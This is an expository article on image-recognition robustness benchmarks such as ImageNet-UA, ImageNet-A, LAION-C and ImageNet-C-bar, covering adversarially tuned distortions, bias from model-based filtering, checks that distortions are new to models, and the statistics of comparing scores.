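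This method requires $A$ to be differentiable, meaning that the program can calculate how a tiny change in each value would affect the result. Kaufmann and colleagues rewrote snow, JPEG compression and pixelation from scratch to make them differentiable. In one comparison, a randomised search with 1,000 tries per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while the step-by-step search, which uses this calculation, reduced it to 7.2%.

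The benchmark has eight core distortions: Glitch, Kaleidoscope, JPEG, pixelation, snow, elastic warping, wood-grain rings and a striped noise called Gabor. A model's score, UA2 (Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy), is its average accuracy over the eight:

$$\text{UA2}(f) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{A}\operatorname{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f)$$

Each distortion has three strengths, and the headline score uses the middle one. Human raters found the images still largely recognisable at that strength. Developers are not allowed to train on the eight distortions, but they can use 11 others to tune their methods.

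### What the search does to a model

ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of clean ImageNet images correctly. Random settings for the eight distortions lower its accuracy by about 21 points, to 55.2%. Searching for the worst settings within the same bound lowers it by about 54 more points, to 1.6%.

The search can also reverse the ranking of models. A ResNet-50 trained on images with small worst-case changes scored 43.2% with random settings, 12 points behind the ordinary ResNet-50. With optimised settings it scored 13.9% and was 12 points ahead. A developer's choice between the two would therefore depend on whether anyone is likely to search for settings that make the model fail.

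The best model in the main comparison was a large version of DINOv2, at 27.7%, but that figure may be too high. A model can do well because no settings within the bound fool it, or because the search failed to find them. When Kaufmann and colleagues tried a stronger search method, AutoAttack, on tiny pixel changes, DINOv2's accuracy fell from 15.3% to 0.0%, while that of a ResNet-50 with adversarial training fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. They did not run the stronger search on the eight visible distortions, so DINOv2's lead there may partly reflect the weaker search missing settings that fool it.

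### Images tuned against one model are much easier for others

Tuning ImageNet-UA's images once and giving every model the same set would take less computation. An experiment by Kaufmann and colleagues shows how this would affect the results. They took 1,000 photographs, tuned the distortions against each of four models in turn, and tested all four models on each set. The table gives average accuracy in percent. ViT-small and the adversarially trained Swin-small are vision transformers, and ConvNeXt-V2-tiny is a modern convolutional network.

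| Model tested | Random settings | Tuned against ResNet-50 | Tuned against ViT-small | Tuned against ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | Tuned against Swin-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.4 | **13.2** | 43.2 | 42.1 | 37.0 |
| ViT-small | 69.2 | 60.0 | **6.5** | 57.3 | 53.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 74.7 | 67.7 | 67.3 | **12.2** | 65.3 |
| Swin-small | 58.2 | 50.4 | 50.1 | 50.1 | **21.4** |

Images tuned against ResNet-50 cost ViT-small 9 points compared with random settings. Images tuned against ViT-small itself cost it 63. The other pairs show the same pattern, though ResNet-50 suffers more than the rest from images meant for someone else. (Its own 13.2% is well above the 1.6% in the main results. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but this experiment may have used weaker distortions.)

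If every model were tested on the same images, tuned against one of them, that model would come last. ViT-small, for example, ranks second of the four models with random settings but last, by a wide margin, on images tuned against it. ImageNet-UA avoids this by repeating the search for every model, but its results then depend on how well each search works.

Tuning lowers accuracy more for some distortions than for others. ResNet-50 gets only 6.3% with random Kaleidoscope polygons, and tuning them lowers that to 4.3%. With Glitch, tuning lowers its accuracy from 55.8% to 10.0%. So for ResNet-50, Kaleidoscope is hard even without tuning, as LAION-C's distortions are meant to be, while most of Glitch's difficulty comes from the tuning.

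### Does the choice of model decide the ranking?

ImageNet-A does give every model the same images, so it is open to the objection that it penalises ResNet-50 and anything similar. The objection is easy to state exactly. If $f$ is the model that did the filtering and $g$ is a new model, then before any human selection $g$'s accuracy on the filtered set is

$$1-\frac{P(f\text{ wrong and }g\text{ wrong})}{P(f\text{ wrong})}$$

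This depends on how many mistakes $g$ makes and how far they overlap with those of $f$. Suppose the filtering model and two new models each get 80% of ordinary photographs right. On the photographs the filtering model gets wrong, a new model that repeats nine tenths of those mistakes will score 10%, and one that repeats half of them will score 50%.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, made this argument about language tests. They wrote that collecting examples on which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. Such filtering rewards models for being different from the filtering model, whether or not they are better. A developer could even game the benchmark by avoiding the filtering model's training data, so that the new model makes different mistakes. They also pointed out that filtering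 removes examples of every skill the filtering model has already mastered, so a new model could lose one of those skills without scoring lower. On ImageNet-A, for example, a model's score would not show that it fails on plain, well-lit dragonflies.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues measured the effect on four English-language datasets with 18 models, using each model in turn as the filter. They trained many simple classifiers on the filtering model's internal representations, removed the test questions that most of these classifiers got right, and tested all 18 models on the remaining questions.

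Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one dataset where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, filtering with the strongest model left none above 45%. But the models' ranking changed with the choice of filter. Almost every model fell several places when the filter was built from the same pre-trained model as its own, and none rose. The questions left after filtering were also the ones on which human annotators had disagreed most, so the comparison between models depended on the most doubtful labels.

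Phang and colleagues offer a milder explanation for the unstable rankings, which is that a strong enough filter leaves every model close to guessing. Scores on two of the datasets clustered between about 35% and 45%, so small random differences were enough to change the order. This explains the general disorder, but not why models related to the filter consistently fell.

### How much of this applies to ImageNet-A

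The evidence from images is more mixed. The freshly trained ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 have scores that differ by less than one photograph out of 7,500, although ResNet-50 should do worse if ImageNet-A is especially unfair to its close relatives. The older VGG networks are less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images yet scored up to 3.0% on ImageNet-A, which is a faint sign of a penalty. But these scores are all so close to zero that a penalty would be hard to detect. Res2Net-50, a direct modification of ResNet-50, reached 14.6%, so being closely related to ResNet-50 did not hurt it much.

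The effect of the filter model is clearer in the spacing of the scores. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) plots the accuracy of 204 models on ImageNet-A against their accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. The plot bends sharply at ResNet-50. Nearly all models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Among more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Unfiltered test sets show no such bend. Models lose less accuracy on them at first, and later models close the gap slowly.

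So ImageNet-A barely separates models weaker than ResNet-50 and exaggerates the differences between stronger ones. A jump from 10% to 50% on it could come with an improvement of five points or less on ordinary photographs, so it isn't necessarily a breakthrough in robustness. Taori and colleagues compare this with Swag, a filtered language test. When Swag came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%, but two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%. They conclude that filtering can produce tests that are hard only for one existing class of models.

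This makes ImageNet-A a poor measuring tool, and its scores need to be read alongside ordinary ImageNet accuracy. I think it still has some use as a collection of hard photographs.

### Ways to reduce the bias

Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of models, so that the penalty doesn't fall on just one. This takes more computation, and it wouldn't help with doubtful labels, since every filter they tried favoured examples that had them.

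*Adversarial NLI* (2019) argues for a different approach, also for language. People write questions to fool a model, other people check the answers, and the process repeats in rounds with stronger models. Checking the answers keeps out broken questions, and new rounds can restore the difficulty when models improve. This approach still seems to penalize the target model, however. When Phang and colleagues tested the model that had been the target in the last two rounds, it scored well below chance on the questions from those rounds.

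A filter can also target a known shortcut, such as answering without using the image. *DatBench* (2026), a collection of tests for vision-language models, had 27 models answer its questions without the images and removed the questions they could still solve. Those questions are poor tests of vision, whoever answers them. This kind of filter doesn't depend on whether models fail when they can see the image, so it is much less likely to select for one model's visual mistakes.

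The most recent example, *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026), pairs undistorted pictures with short questions, such as how many rings have the same colour or which way a fox is looking. Three people had to answer each question correctly before it could enter the benchmark, and the team removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone. They then used models to remove questions that had become too easy, whereas ImageNet-A filtered with models first. The best of eight current models, GPT-6-Astra, solved 65.6% of the remaining 2,876 questions, and no model solved more than 27.5% of the counting questions.

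Because people judge the questions first, a model's failure never serves as evidence that a question is good. The selection effect remains, though, because the last step still drops questions that models can answer. Su and colleagues say that the scores describe the retained questions and don't estimate how often models make mistakes in everyday use.

The questions are also selected by human answers. A question that 90% of adults would get right has a 73% chance of being answered correctly by all three people, so a new group of people would not score 100%. The scoring, by contrast, favors models, because a model gets credit if any one of three attempts is correct. A model with a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt would also score about 66%.

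The designer of a distorted-image benchmark could borrow the human part of this procedure without the final filter. A program would distort photographs with random settings, people would try to name the objects, and the benchmark would keep every image that enough people recognised, including those that models find easy. Models would score higher on average, and the benchmark would saturate sooner. But since the designer would not use models to choose the images, the ranking of models could not be a by-product of that choice.

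## Checking that the distortions are new to the models

Choosing images without a model's help keeps the ranking fair, but the models may still have trained on many similar images, as happened with ImageNet-C. So a benchmark's builders also need evidence that a distortion is absent from the training data or very rare there. This evidence is hard to get when the training set contains several hundred million images that nobody has looked through.

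To check that LAION-C's distortions were new to the models, Li and colleagues searched the training data for them, compared models' accuracy on old and new distortions, and measured a statistical distance between collections of images. All three checks suggest that LAION-C's distortions are less familiar to the models than ImageNet-C's, but none proves that they are absent from the training data.

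### Searching for similar pictures

The matches that Li and colleagues found in LAION-400M show that it contains ImageNet-C's distortions, because a few examples are enough to prove that a distortion is present. Searching is much less useful for showing that a new distortion is absent. A caption search misses every picture whose caption doesn't mention the effect, and the caption of a photographic mosaic may name only the person it portrays.

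Li and colleagues don't report running the same search for their six distortions. It would probably have found similar images, since photographic mosaics are common on posters and glitch art is an established style. Such images may be too rare to matter, or may not look much like LAION-C's, but a published count would be better evidence than the expectation that they are rare.

### Low accuracy as a sign of novelty

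The second check compares how difficult different tests are for the same models. If models solve a test almost perfectly, either they generalise very well or the test isn't really OOD. If the same models score much lower on another test, that test is probably further from their training data. Models scored lower on LAION-C than on the 16-class version of ImageNet-C, and their scores were much more spread out.

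Treating low scores as evidence that the images are unfamiliar makes the reasoning circular, because the benchmark is meant to use those same scores to show how badly models cope with unfamiliar images. Familiar distortions can also be difficult. When blur is very heavy, models can only guess, although the web is full of blurred photographs.

High scores are just as ambiguous. The vision transformer that averaged 98.6% on the Luminance Checkerboard may generalise very well, or it may have trained on something similar. Li and colleagues call the best models' results reassuring because they see them as progress in handling unexpected input. That interpretation needs evidence, other than accuracy, that the distortions were new to the models.

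### Fréchet Inception Distance

The third check provides some. Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, is a measure that researchers devised to judge image generators by comparing generated pictures with real ones. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its features. For two collections $a$ and $b$, one computes the mean $\mu$ of the features and their covariance $\Sigma$, which records how they vary together. Then

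$$\text{FID}(a,b) = \|\mu_a-\mu_b\|^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_a+\Sigma_b-2(\Sigma_a\Sigma_b)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term grows as the means move apart and the second as the covariances become more different, so two collections with the same mean and covariance have an FID of 0. The "Inception" in the name is the network that originally supplied the features, but Li and colleagues used a vision transformer trained with the CLIP method. They found an FID of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

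So LAION-C's images differ more from typical web images, at least in CLIP's features. But FID compares whole collections, and a large collection can contain millions of distorted images that barely change its average. Suppose 1% of LAION-400M, or four million images, looked exactly like LAION-C's. The distance between the two collections' means would be 1% smaller than without those images, and its square about 2% smaller. If the FID came entirely from this squared distance, it would be about 69 instead of 70.

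A stronger distortion also generally raises the FID, whether or not the training data contains that distortion, because it pushes features further from those of ordinary photographs. LAION-C is the harder benchmark, so some of the gap between 70 and 40 may reflect how badly its images are damaged. Both benchmarks also start from ImageNet photographs, which differ from LAION's mix of images even before distortion. Li and colleagues don't give the FID for the undistorted photographs, which would show how much of each figure comes from the distortions.

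### Measuring the nearest match instead of the average

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, developed a measure that avoids the problem with averages. They studied data augmentation, the practice of training a model on randomly altered copies of its training images. Developers who reported ImageNet-C scores usually left its 15 distortions out of their augmentations, but Mintun and colleagues suspected that this wasn't enough to make the distortions new to the models.

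A small experiment shows why. They trained models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, with various augmentations other than motion blur, and then tested them on motion-blurred pictures. Models trained with geometric changes, such as shifts, did much better than a model trained on clean images, but colour changes didn't help. Geometric changes helped because the training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each picture, and overlaid shifted copies look like motion blur.

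To measure this kind of resemblance, they gave each alteration $t$ a position in a feature space:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_S}\left[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\right]$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the output of the last hidden layer of a network trained without special augmentation, and $D_S$ is a random sample of images. The subtraction removes most of what depends on the content of the picture, and averaging the remainder over the sample gives the typical effect of the alteration. Two alterations with similar effects lie close together even if their programs have nothing in common.

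The minimal sample distance then compares a training scheme $p_a$ with a test distortion $p_c$. One draws a large set $A$ of alterations from the scheme and keeps only the one closest to the average test distortion:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in A\sim p_a}\left\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\right\|$$

Mintun and colleagues took the minimum because a network needs very few relevant examples to learn a distortion. They trained models on mixtures of motion blur and impulse noise, which scatters stray bright and dark pixels, and tested them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in the mixture fell, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error rate and the minimal sample distance stayed low until the share was almost zero. FID would have the same weakness as the distance between the averages, so it could be large even when the training set contains enough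 of a distortion for a model to learn it.

They then built 512 training schemes from every combination of nine basic edits and compared the distances with the models' errors. The rank correlation between distance and error exceeded 0.6 for 12 of CIFAR-10-C's 15 distortions. It reached 0.90 for impulse noise but was only 0.27 for brightness.

### Ten new distortions of equal difficulty

Mintun and colleagues used the same feature space to build ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$ (read "C-bar"), a benchmark of distortions unlike those in ImageNet-C. They started with 30 candidates, adapted from image filters and noise programs available online, and gave each one ten strengths at which people could still interpret the pictures.

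They first controlled for difficulty, because picking the most distant candidates directly would mostly have selected the most destructive ones at their highest strengths. The same confusion of distance with severity affects LAION-C's FID. They sampled 100,000 possible benchmarks of ten distortions each and kept only those on which an ordinary ResNet-50's error rate was within one percentage point of its error rate on ImageNet-C. For each distortion in a possible benchmark, they measured the distance to its nearest counterpart in ImageNet-C. They then chose the ten distortions that added most to these distances on average. These include plasma noise, concentric sine waves, sparkles, a checkerboard that blanks out squares, and the ripples of light at the bottom of a swimming pool.

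Every augmentation method tested had a higher error rate on the new set. The table shows a selection, with error rates in percent. The last two columns show each method's improvement over ordinary training, in percentage points.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$ | Change | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
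| Ordinary training | 58.1 | 57.7 | −0.4 | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | +0.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | +3.2 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | +7.3 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | +7.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, loses 7.3 points, nearly all its advantage. It had looked as good as AugMix, which combines many different edits, because several distortions in ImageNet-C resemble noise. The combination in the last row also loses 7.3 points but keeps more than half of a much larger gain, so the change in error alone is a poor summary. AutoAugment, which chooses edits by an automated search, loses only 0.7 points, but its gain was small to begin with.

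These results are easier to interpret than LAION-C's because the difficulty is fixed. The new set is no harder for an ordinary ResNet-50, so extra difficulty probably doesn't explain the losses. Five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation also showed no consistent decline.

However, the ranking depends on a few distortions. Without the checkerboard and blue sample noise, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have error rates of 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. Blue sample noise arguably shouldn't have been in the set, since Mintun and colleagues admit that it is conceptually similar to impulse noise and suggest that its large distance may be a failure of their measure.

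The distortions in ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$ are also new only in comparison with ImageNet-C. Nobody selected them for being rare on the web. Applying the same measure to web data is not easy, because $f(t)$ requires each picture before and after the alteration, and a glitched photograph on a website usually comes without its original.

### Removing similar images from the training data

With web data one can still look for the nearest matching image. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, did this for several test sets that share ImageNet's classes. For each test image $t_i$ and training set $D$ they computed

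$$s_i = \max_{x\in D} s(t_i,x)$$

where $s$ is the similarity of two images in CLIP's features, with 1 as the highest value. They counted an image as a near duplicate if its distance was below 0.05.

| Test set | Images | With near duplicates in ImageNet's training set | With near duplicates in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 1,336 | 70 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 50,889 | 18 | 1,553 |
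| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 30,000 | 104 | 297 |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 10 | 5 |
| ObjectNet (unusual poses and angles) | 18,574 | 0 | 0 |

ImageNet-Sketch was a sensible OOD test for models trained on ImageNet, but about 3% of its drawings have near duplicates in LAION-400M. LAION-C distorts 4,368 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. At the rates in the first row, about six of them would have near duplicates in LAION-400M and about 117 in ImageNet's training set. All 16 image classifiers in LAION-C's main results were trained on that training set, but the duplicates would be under 3% of the photographs, so they can't have much effect on the scores.

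CLIP was more accurate on drawings that resembled its training data. It correctly classified 35% of the drawings with no close match there and up to 69% of those with near duplicates. But the drawings without close matches may also be odder, and so harder to classify. To separate the two explanations, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed images from the training data and retrained CLIP from scratch.

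Researchers started from 201 million training images, which included ImageNet's training set. For each drawing in the ImageNet-Sketch test set, they deleted every image that resembled it more closely than its nearest match in ImageNet did, so that CLIP's training data contained no closer match than ImageNet's. Removing these 8.3 million images lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch from 50.2% to 44.8%. The same procedure for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy there from 72.9% to 69.5%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would get only about 14% of the drawings right, so close matches explain just a small part of CLIP's advantage.

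The deletion removed drawings similar to the test drawings but left millions of others in the training data, so the result doesn't show that CLIP can generalise from photographs to drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sample contamination, in which the training data contains images similar to the test images, from domain contamination, in which it contains the same style of picture with different content. After a similar deletion for six test sets at once, at least 6.4% of the remaining images were drawings, paintings or other renditions.

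This time the team wanted to remove the whole style. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 12,000 test images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, mainly by whether a picture preserved fine texture. Then they trained classifiers on some of these labels and used them to sort 200 million images. The strict settings kept about 57 million natural images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* compares CLIP trained on these with CLIP trained on a random sample of the same size:

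| Training images | Accuracy on natural test images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural images | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 57 million random LAION images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on natural images was slightly higher. Replacing 13 million of the natural images with renditions brought accuracy on renditions back to 40.8%. The pattern held for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images.

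In a test on held-out LAION images, about 5% of those that the classifier passed as natural were something else. At that rate, the full natural set would contain nearly three million such images. Many of these are presumably borderline. But if a few relevant examples help a lot, as they did with impulse noise, 17.8% may still overestimate what CLIP can do without training on any renditions.

For distortions, too, a check should look for the general kind of picture. Web data collected before LAION-C existed can't contain its exact images, but it can contain other glitched photographs and mosaics. The same method would work here. Researchers could label some web images, train a classifier to find glitches and mosaics, remove them, train CLIP again and see whether its LAION-C score falls. A fall would show that earlier exposure had helped. If the score didn't fall, that would be much better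 evidence of novelty than an FID of 70.

Li and colleagues argue that rigorous measurement needs a precise definition of each domain, and that distortions are too vague to define that way. This is fair for blur, which varies continuously, but a photographic mosaic seems easier to define than a "rendition". The experiment is also feasible, since each CLIP model in the study of renditions took several days to train on a single machine with four or eight graphics processors.

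### New to which model?

Li and colleagues compared LAION-C with only one training collection, LAION. But the two highest-scoring models, both versions of EVA, learned from merged collections of 30 million and 38 million images. They also learned to reproduce features from CLIP-type models, which linked them indirectly to web-scale data. OpenAI hasn't released the 400 million images used to train the original CLIP, and outsiders can't search the training data of GPT-4o or Gemini. For such models, benchmark builders can only assume that the training data resembles an open collection like LAION.

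A distortion can also be familiar because of how a model was trained. EVA uses masked image modelling, in which the model predicts what belongs in the missing patches of a picture. Stickers and geometric shapes also hide parts of a picture, and Li and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may explain why models do so well on them. The two EVA models lead on Geometric Shapes with 81.0% and 76.4%, against 64.4% for the next image classifier, although the published numbers for this distortion are in some doubt. If the explanation is right, the task of recognising a partly hidden picture is partly familiar even though the pictures with shapes on them are new. Neither a search nor an FID would reveal this, because both use only the stored images.

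To adapt Mintun's measure to this case, a benchmark builder could include the patches that a training method removes among the sampled alterations and compute their distance from the stickers and shapes.

### Keeping distortions new after publication

Distortions shown to be new to models when a benchmark is released may not stay new. LAION-C's images and code are public, so anyone can apply its six distortions to other photographs and train a model on the results. Li and colleagues did this to find out how much usable signal the distortions leave, and accuracy rose sharply.

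The LAION-C paper asks others not to train on the dataset except for analysis. This request depends on good faith and leaves some cases unclear. For example, the adaptation method in *Back to Source* keeps the network's weights fixed and learns a small set of additional inputs from the distorted images as they arrive, so that their features move back towards those of clean images. It never uses the correct labels, so it is unclear whether this counts as training on LAION-C. The research is clearly legitimate, but after a few batches of mosaics, the distortion is no longer new to the adapted model. Such scores belong in a separate list from those of models that process each image without adapting to earlier ones.

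Recent work on contamination gives reasons not to rely on good faith alone. *MMBench-Live* (2026), which presents a continuously updated test for vision-language models, cites earlier findings that more than 16% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used text benchmark, had leaked into training data examined for the language model Llama 2. Controlled experiments have found that even limited leakage can raise scores considerably, especially for larger models. These findings concern leaked questions and answers. A leaked distortion is arguably worse, because a program can apply it to any number of new photographs for training, and changing the test photographs won't make the distortion new to the models again.

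It may be possible to detect models that have trained on a benchmark. *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025) deliberately trained two open vision-language models, LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, on test data and then tested them on altered versions of the questions. The method identified the contaminated models under all four training strategies. A distortion benchmark could do something similar by pairing each public distortion with an unpublished one of equal difficulty. A model that does much better on the public one has probably trained on it. The two would have to look quite different, though, because Mintun and colleagues found that training on one distortion also helps with similar-looking ones.

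That would require keeping some distortions secret, which Mintun and colleagues also favour for a more basic reason. They treat augmentations as a training set and test distortions as a test set, and point out that both are tiny, with around ten basic edits in the first and 15 distortions in the second. Machine-learning researchers would normally reserve a separate test set in that situation, so Mintun and colleagues propose using one group of distortions to develop methods and another, dissimilar group for the final test.

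Keeping a benchmark secret has drawbacks. Somebody has to run every model or accept submissions, and a company that offers its model only over the internet receives each secret image when the organiser tests that model. Outsiders also can't check the work. They can see the oddities in LAION-C's mosaic and sticker settings only because Li and colleagues published those settings.

If the organiser makes new distortions for each round, they don't have to stay secret for long, because the organiser can publish them when the round ends. But a score of 60% in one round and 65% in the next may only mean that the second set was easier. Mintun's selection procedure could partly solve this problem. The organiser would keep one old model fixed and choose each new set so that this model makes the same number of errors on it. The sets could still differ in difficulty for other models or for people. LAION-C's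 human scores took 11,400 laboratory trials, and each new set would need its own trials. Good distortions may also run out, because each new one has to be unlike all the earlier ones and still leave the object recognisable.

It is probably most practical to combine a public set for development with a small secret set that the organiser publishes and replaces after each round. Many builders do nothing like this. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) used 20 distortions largely in the style of ImageNet-C, and *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) turned the same families into a fixed test for models that take both images and text. Tests like these can show whether a model withstands the ordinary blur and noise it will meet in use, and for that purpose it doesn't matter that the distortions have been public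 since 2019.

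## Setting the task, the severity levels and the ceiling

Besides creating new distortions, the designer of a test has to decide which answers to offer, how many photographs to use and how strong to make each distortion, and then check that the hardest images are still solvable. Readers need to know these choices to interpret an accuracy of 50%.

### Sixteen classes instead of a thousand

LAION-C has 16 classes because Li and colleagues wanted to test people as well as models, and an experiment with hundreds of classes could not be run with enough participants. They adapted a 2018 design by Geirhos and colleagues. Their version groups ImageNet's fine-grained classes into ball, bird, boat, bottle, butterfly, car and truck, cat, chair, dog, fish, fruit, instrument, primate, snake, timekeeping and tool. The categories are broad, so lions count as cats, couches as chairs and whales as fish, and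 a photograph of someone playing with a ball counts as "ball".

According to the dataset's documentation, the team drew 500 validation photographs at random for each superclass, then removed by hand those that didn't clearly belong to just one superclass or that only someone with particular cultural knowledge could classify. This left 273 per superclass. The figure of 500 can't be right for every superclass, because ImageNet has only six butterfly classes with 50 validation photographs each. The team therefore started with at most 300 butterflies and kept at least 91% of them, rather than the 55% that 273 out of 500 would imply. They probably trimmed every superclass to the size of the smallest.

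Filtering and merging make the labels much more reliable. ViT-H, the large vision transformer that scored 89.0% on the mildest mosaics, classifies 88.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly with 1,000 classes and 99.8% with 16. The two sets of photographs differ, so the class design doesn't explain the whole gap. Because the model gets only 0.2% of clean pictures wrong with 16 classes, nearly every mistake it makes on a distorted picture comes from the distortion. A test with all 1,000 classes can't support that conclusion if about 12% of the labels are wrong, as Volkov and colleagues found.

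In return, the test does not measure whether a model can make fine distinctions. A model that mistakes a beagle for a basset is still marked correct, so a distortion that erases fine texture but keeps the rough outline will lower accuracy less than it would with 1,000 classes. Chance accuracy is also higher, at 6.25% instead of 0.1%, and a model that could tell only whether a picture shows an animal would score 12.5%.

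The image classifiers still produce 1,000 probabilities, which the team has to turn into one of 16 answers. For each superclass $S$, they average the probabilities of the ImageNet classes $c$ that belong to it, and the highest average wins:

$$\hat S(x)=\underset{S}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{c\in S}p(c|x)$$

Adding the probabilities instead would favour superclasses with many members, such as dog. Averaging is the correct adjustment if the probabilities are accurate, because each of the six butterfly classes supplies about 45 test photographs and each class in a large superclass supplies far fewer. But averaging can overturn a confident answer. Suppose "dog" has 60 classes, and a model gives 60% to one breed, 0% to the others and 7% in total to the six butterfly classes. The averages are 1.0% for dog and 1.2% for butterfly, so the recorded answer is "butterfly". That's reasonable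 only if the model's probabilities are accurate, which is doubtful for pictures unlike anything it trained on. GPT-4o and Gemini choose a name from the list directly, so their task is slightly different.

### How large a difference counts

Each condition, meaning one distortion at one severity level, has 16 × 273 = 4,368 images. For a model with an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{4368}}\approx 0.76\text{ points}$$

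The standard error of the difference between two models, treated as independent, is $\sqrt2$ times larger, or 1.07 points, and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 2.1 points. Li and colleagues write that a 3% difference between models is significant at their sample size, which is consistent with this margin.

That holds for a single comparison chosen in advance. The 16 image classifiers in the main results form 120 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about six pairs would seem to differ even if all the models were equally good. A strict correction for 120 comparisons raises the required gap to about 3.8 points. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, applies this kind of correction to every pair of models so that researchers can't report only the convenient ones. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the required gap is about 3.5 points even for one comparison, because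 the team tested them on only 100 photographs per superclass, or 1,600 images per condition.

All models see the same photographs, however, and this makes comparisons more precise. Models tend to fail on the same difficult pictures, so much of the luck in choosing the pictures cancels out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends a paired standard error wherever possible. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual images, then

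$$SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\rho\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

With $\rho=0.5$, the margin of 2.1 points shrinks to 1.5. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends the paired test to any number of models, so a researcher could first test whether the 16 models differ at all. Both methods need each model's answer to each image, not just averages.

The overall score tempts people into a different mistake. It averages over 131,040 images, and putting that number into the first formula gives a margin of only 0.4 points between two models. But these are 30 versions of the same 4,368 photographs. If one model is better at recognising an oddly posed dog, it will probably be better on several versions of that dog. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard adjustment, the design effect:

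$$DE=1+(m-1)\,ICC$$

Here $m$ is the number of related items, 30 in this case. The intra-cluster correlation, $ICC$, measures how closely the gap between two models on one version of a photograph matches the gap on the others. The margin grows with the square root of $DE$.

| Intra-cluster correlation | Design effect | 95% margin on the overall score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
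| 0.3 | 9.7 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 30 | 2.1 |

Nobody has published the correlation for LAION-C, so the true margin could be anywhere in this range, and in the worst case the 30 versions add no precision.

The small number of distortions is a further limit. The best model, the larger EVA, leads the vision transformer trained with OpenAI's CLIP method by 67.5% to 57.8%, which is far beyond any of these margins. But its lead is 25.6 points on Geometric Shapes and 31.0 on Stickers, and on the other four distortions the two models differ by 0.3 points on average. Six distortions are a small sample for judging which model copes better with unfamiliar distortions in general. Treated as a random sample, they give a lead of about 10 points with a margin of error of about 16. Narrowing that margin would take more distortions rather than more photographs.

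### Calibrating the levels

The severity levels follow a practice from psychophysics, the experimental study of perception, where researchers vary a stimulus from very easy to impossible. Li and colleagues set the top level of each distortion so that the accuracy of either people or a ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, fell to chance. They chose the lower levels so that accuracy declined gradually.

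This gives every distortion a wide range of difficulty, but that range depends partly on one model. If ViT-B is unusually bad at a distortion, it reaches chance at a fairly mild setting, so the top level is mild for other models and for humans. ViT-B's weaknesses therefore affect which distortions look hard. The bias should be much smaller than in ImageNet-A, because ViT-B affected only the strength settings, not the choice of individual images.

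The paper doesn't list which distortions people failed on and which ViT-B failed on. ViT-B presumably failed on Vertical Lines, since people outperformed every model at the top level, including ViT-H, which scored 19.4%. Stronger models often score well above chance at level 5. For example, ViT-H scores 47.1% on Glitched and 56.6% on the Luminance Checkerboard.

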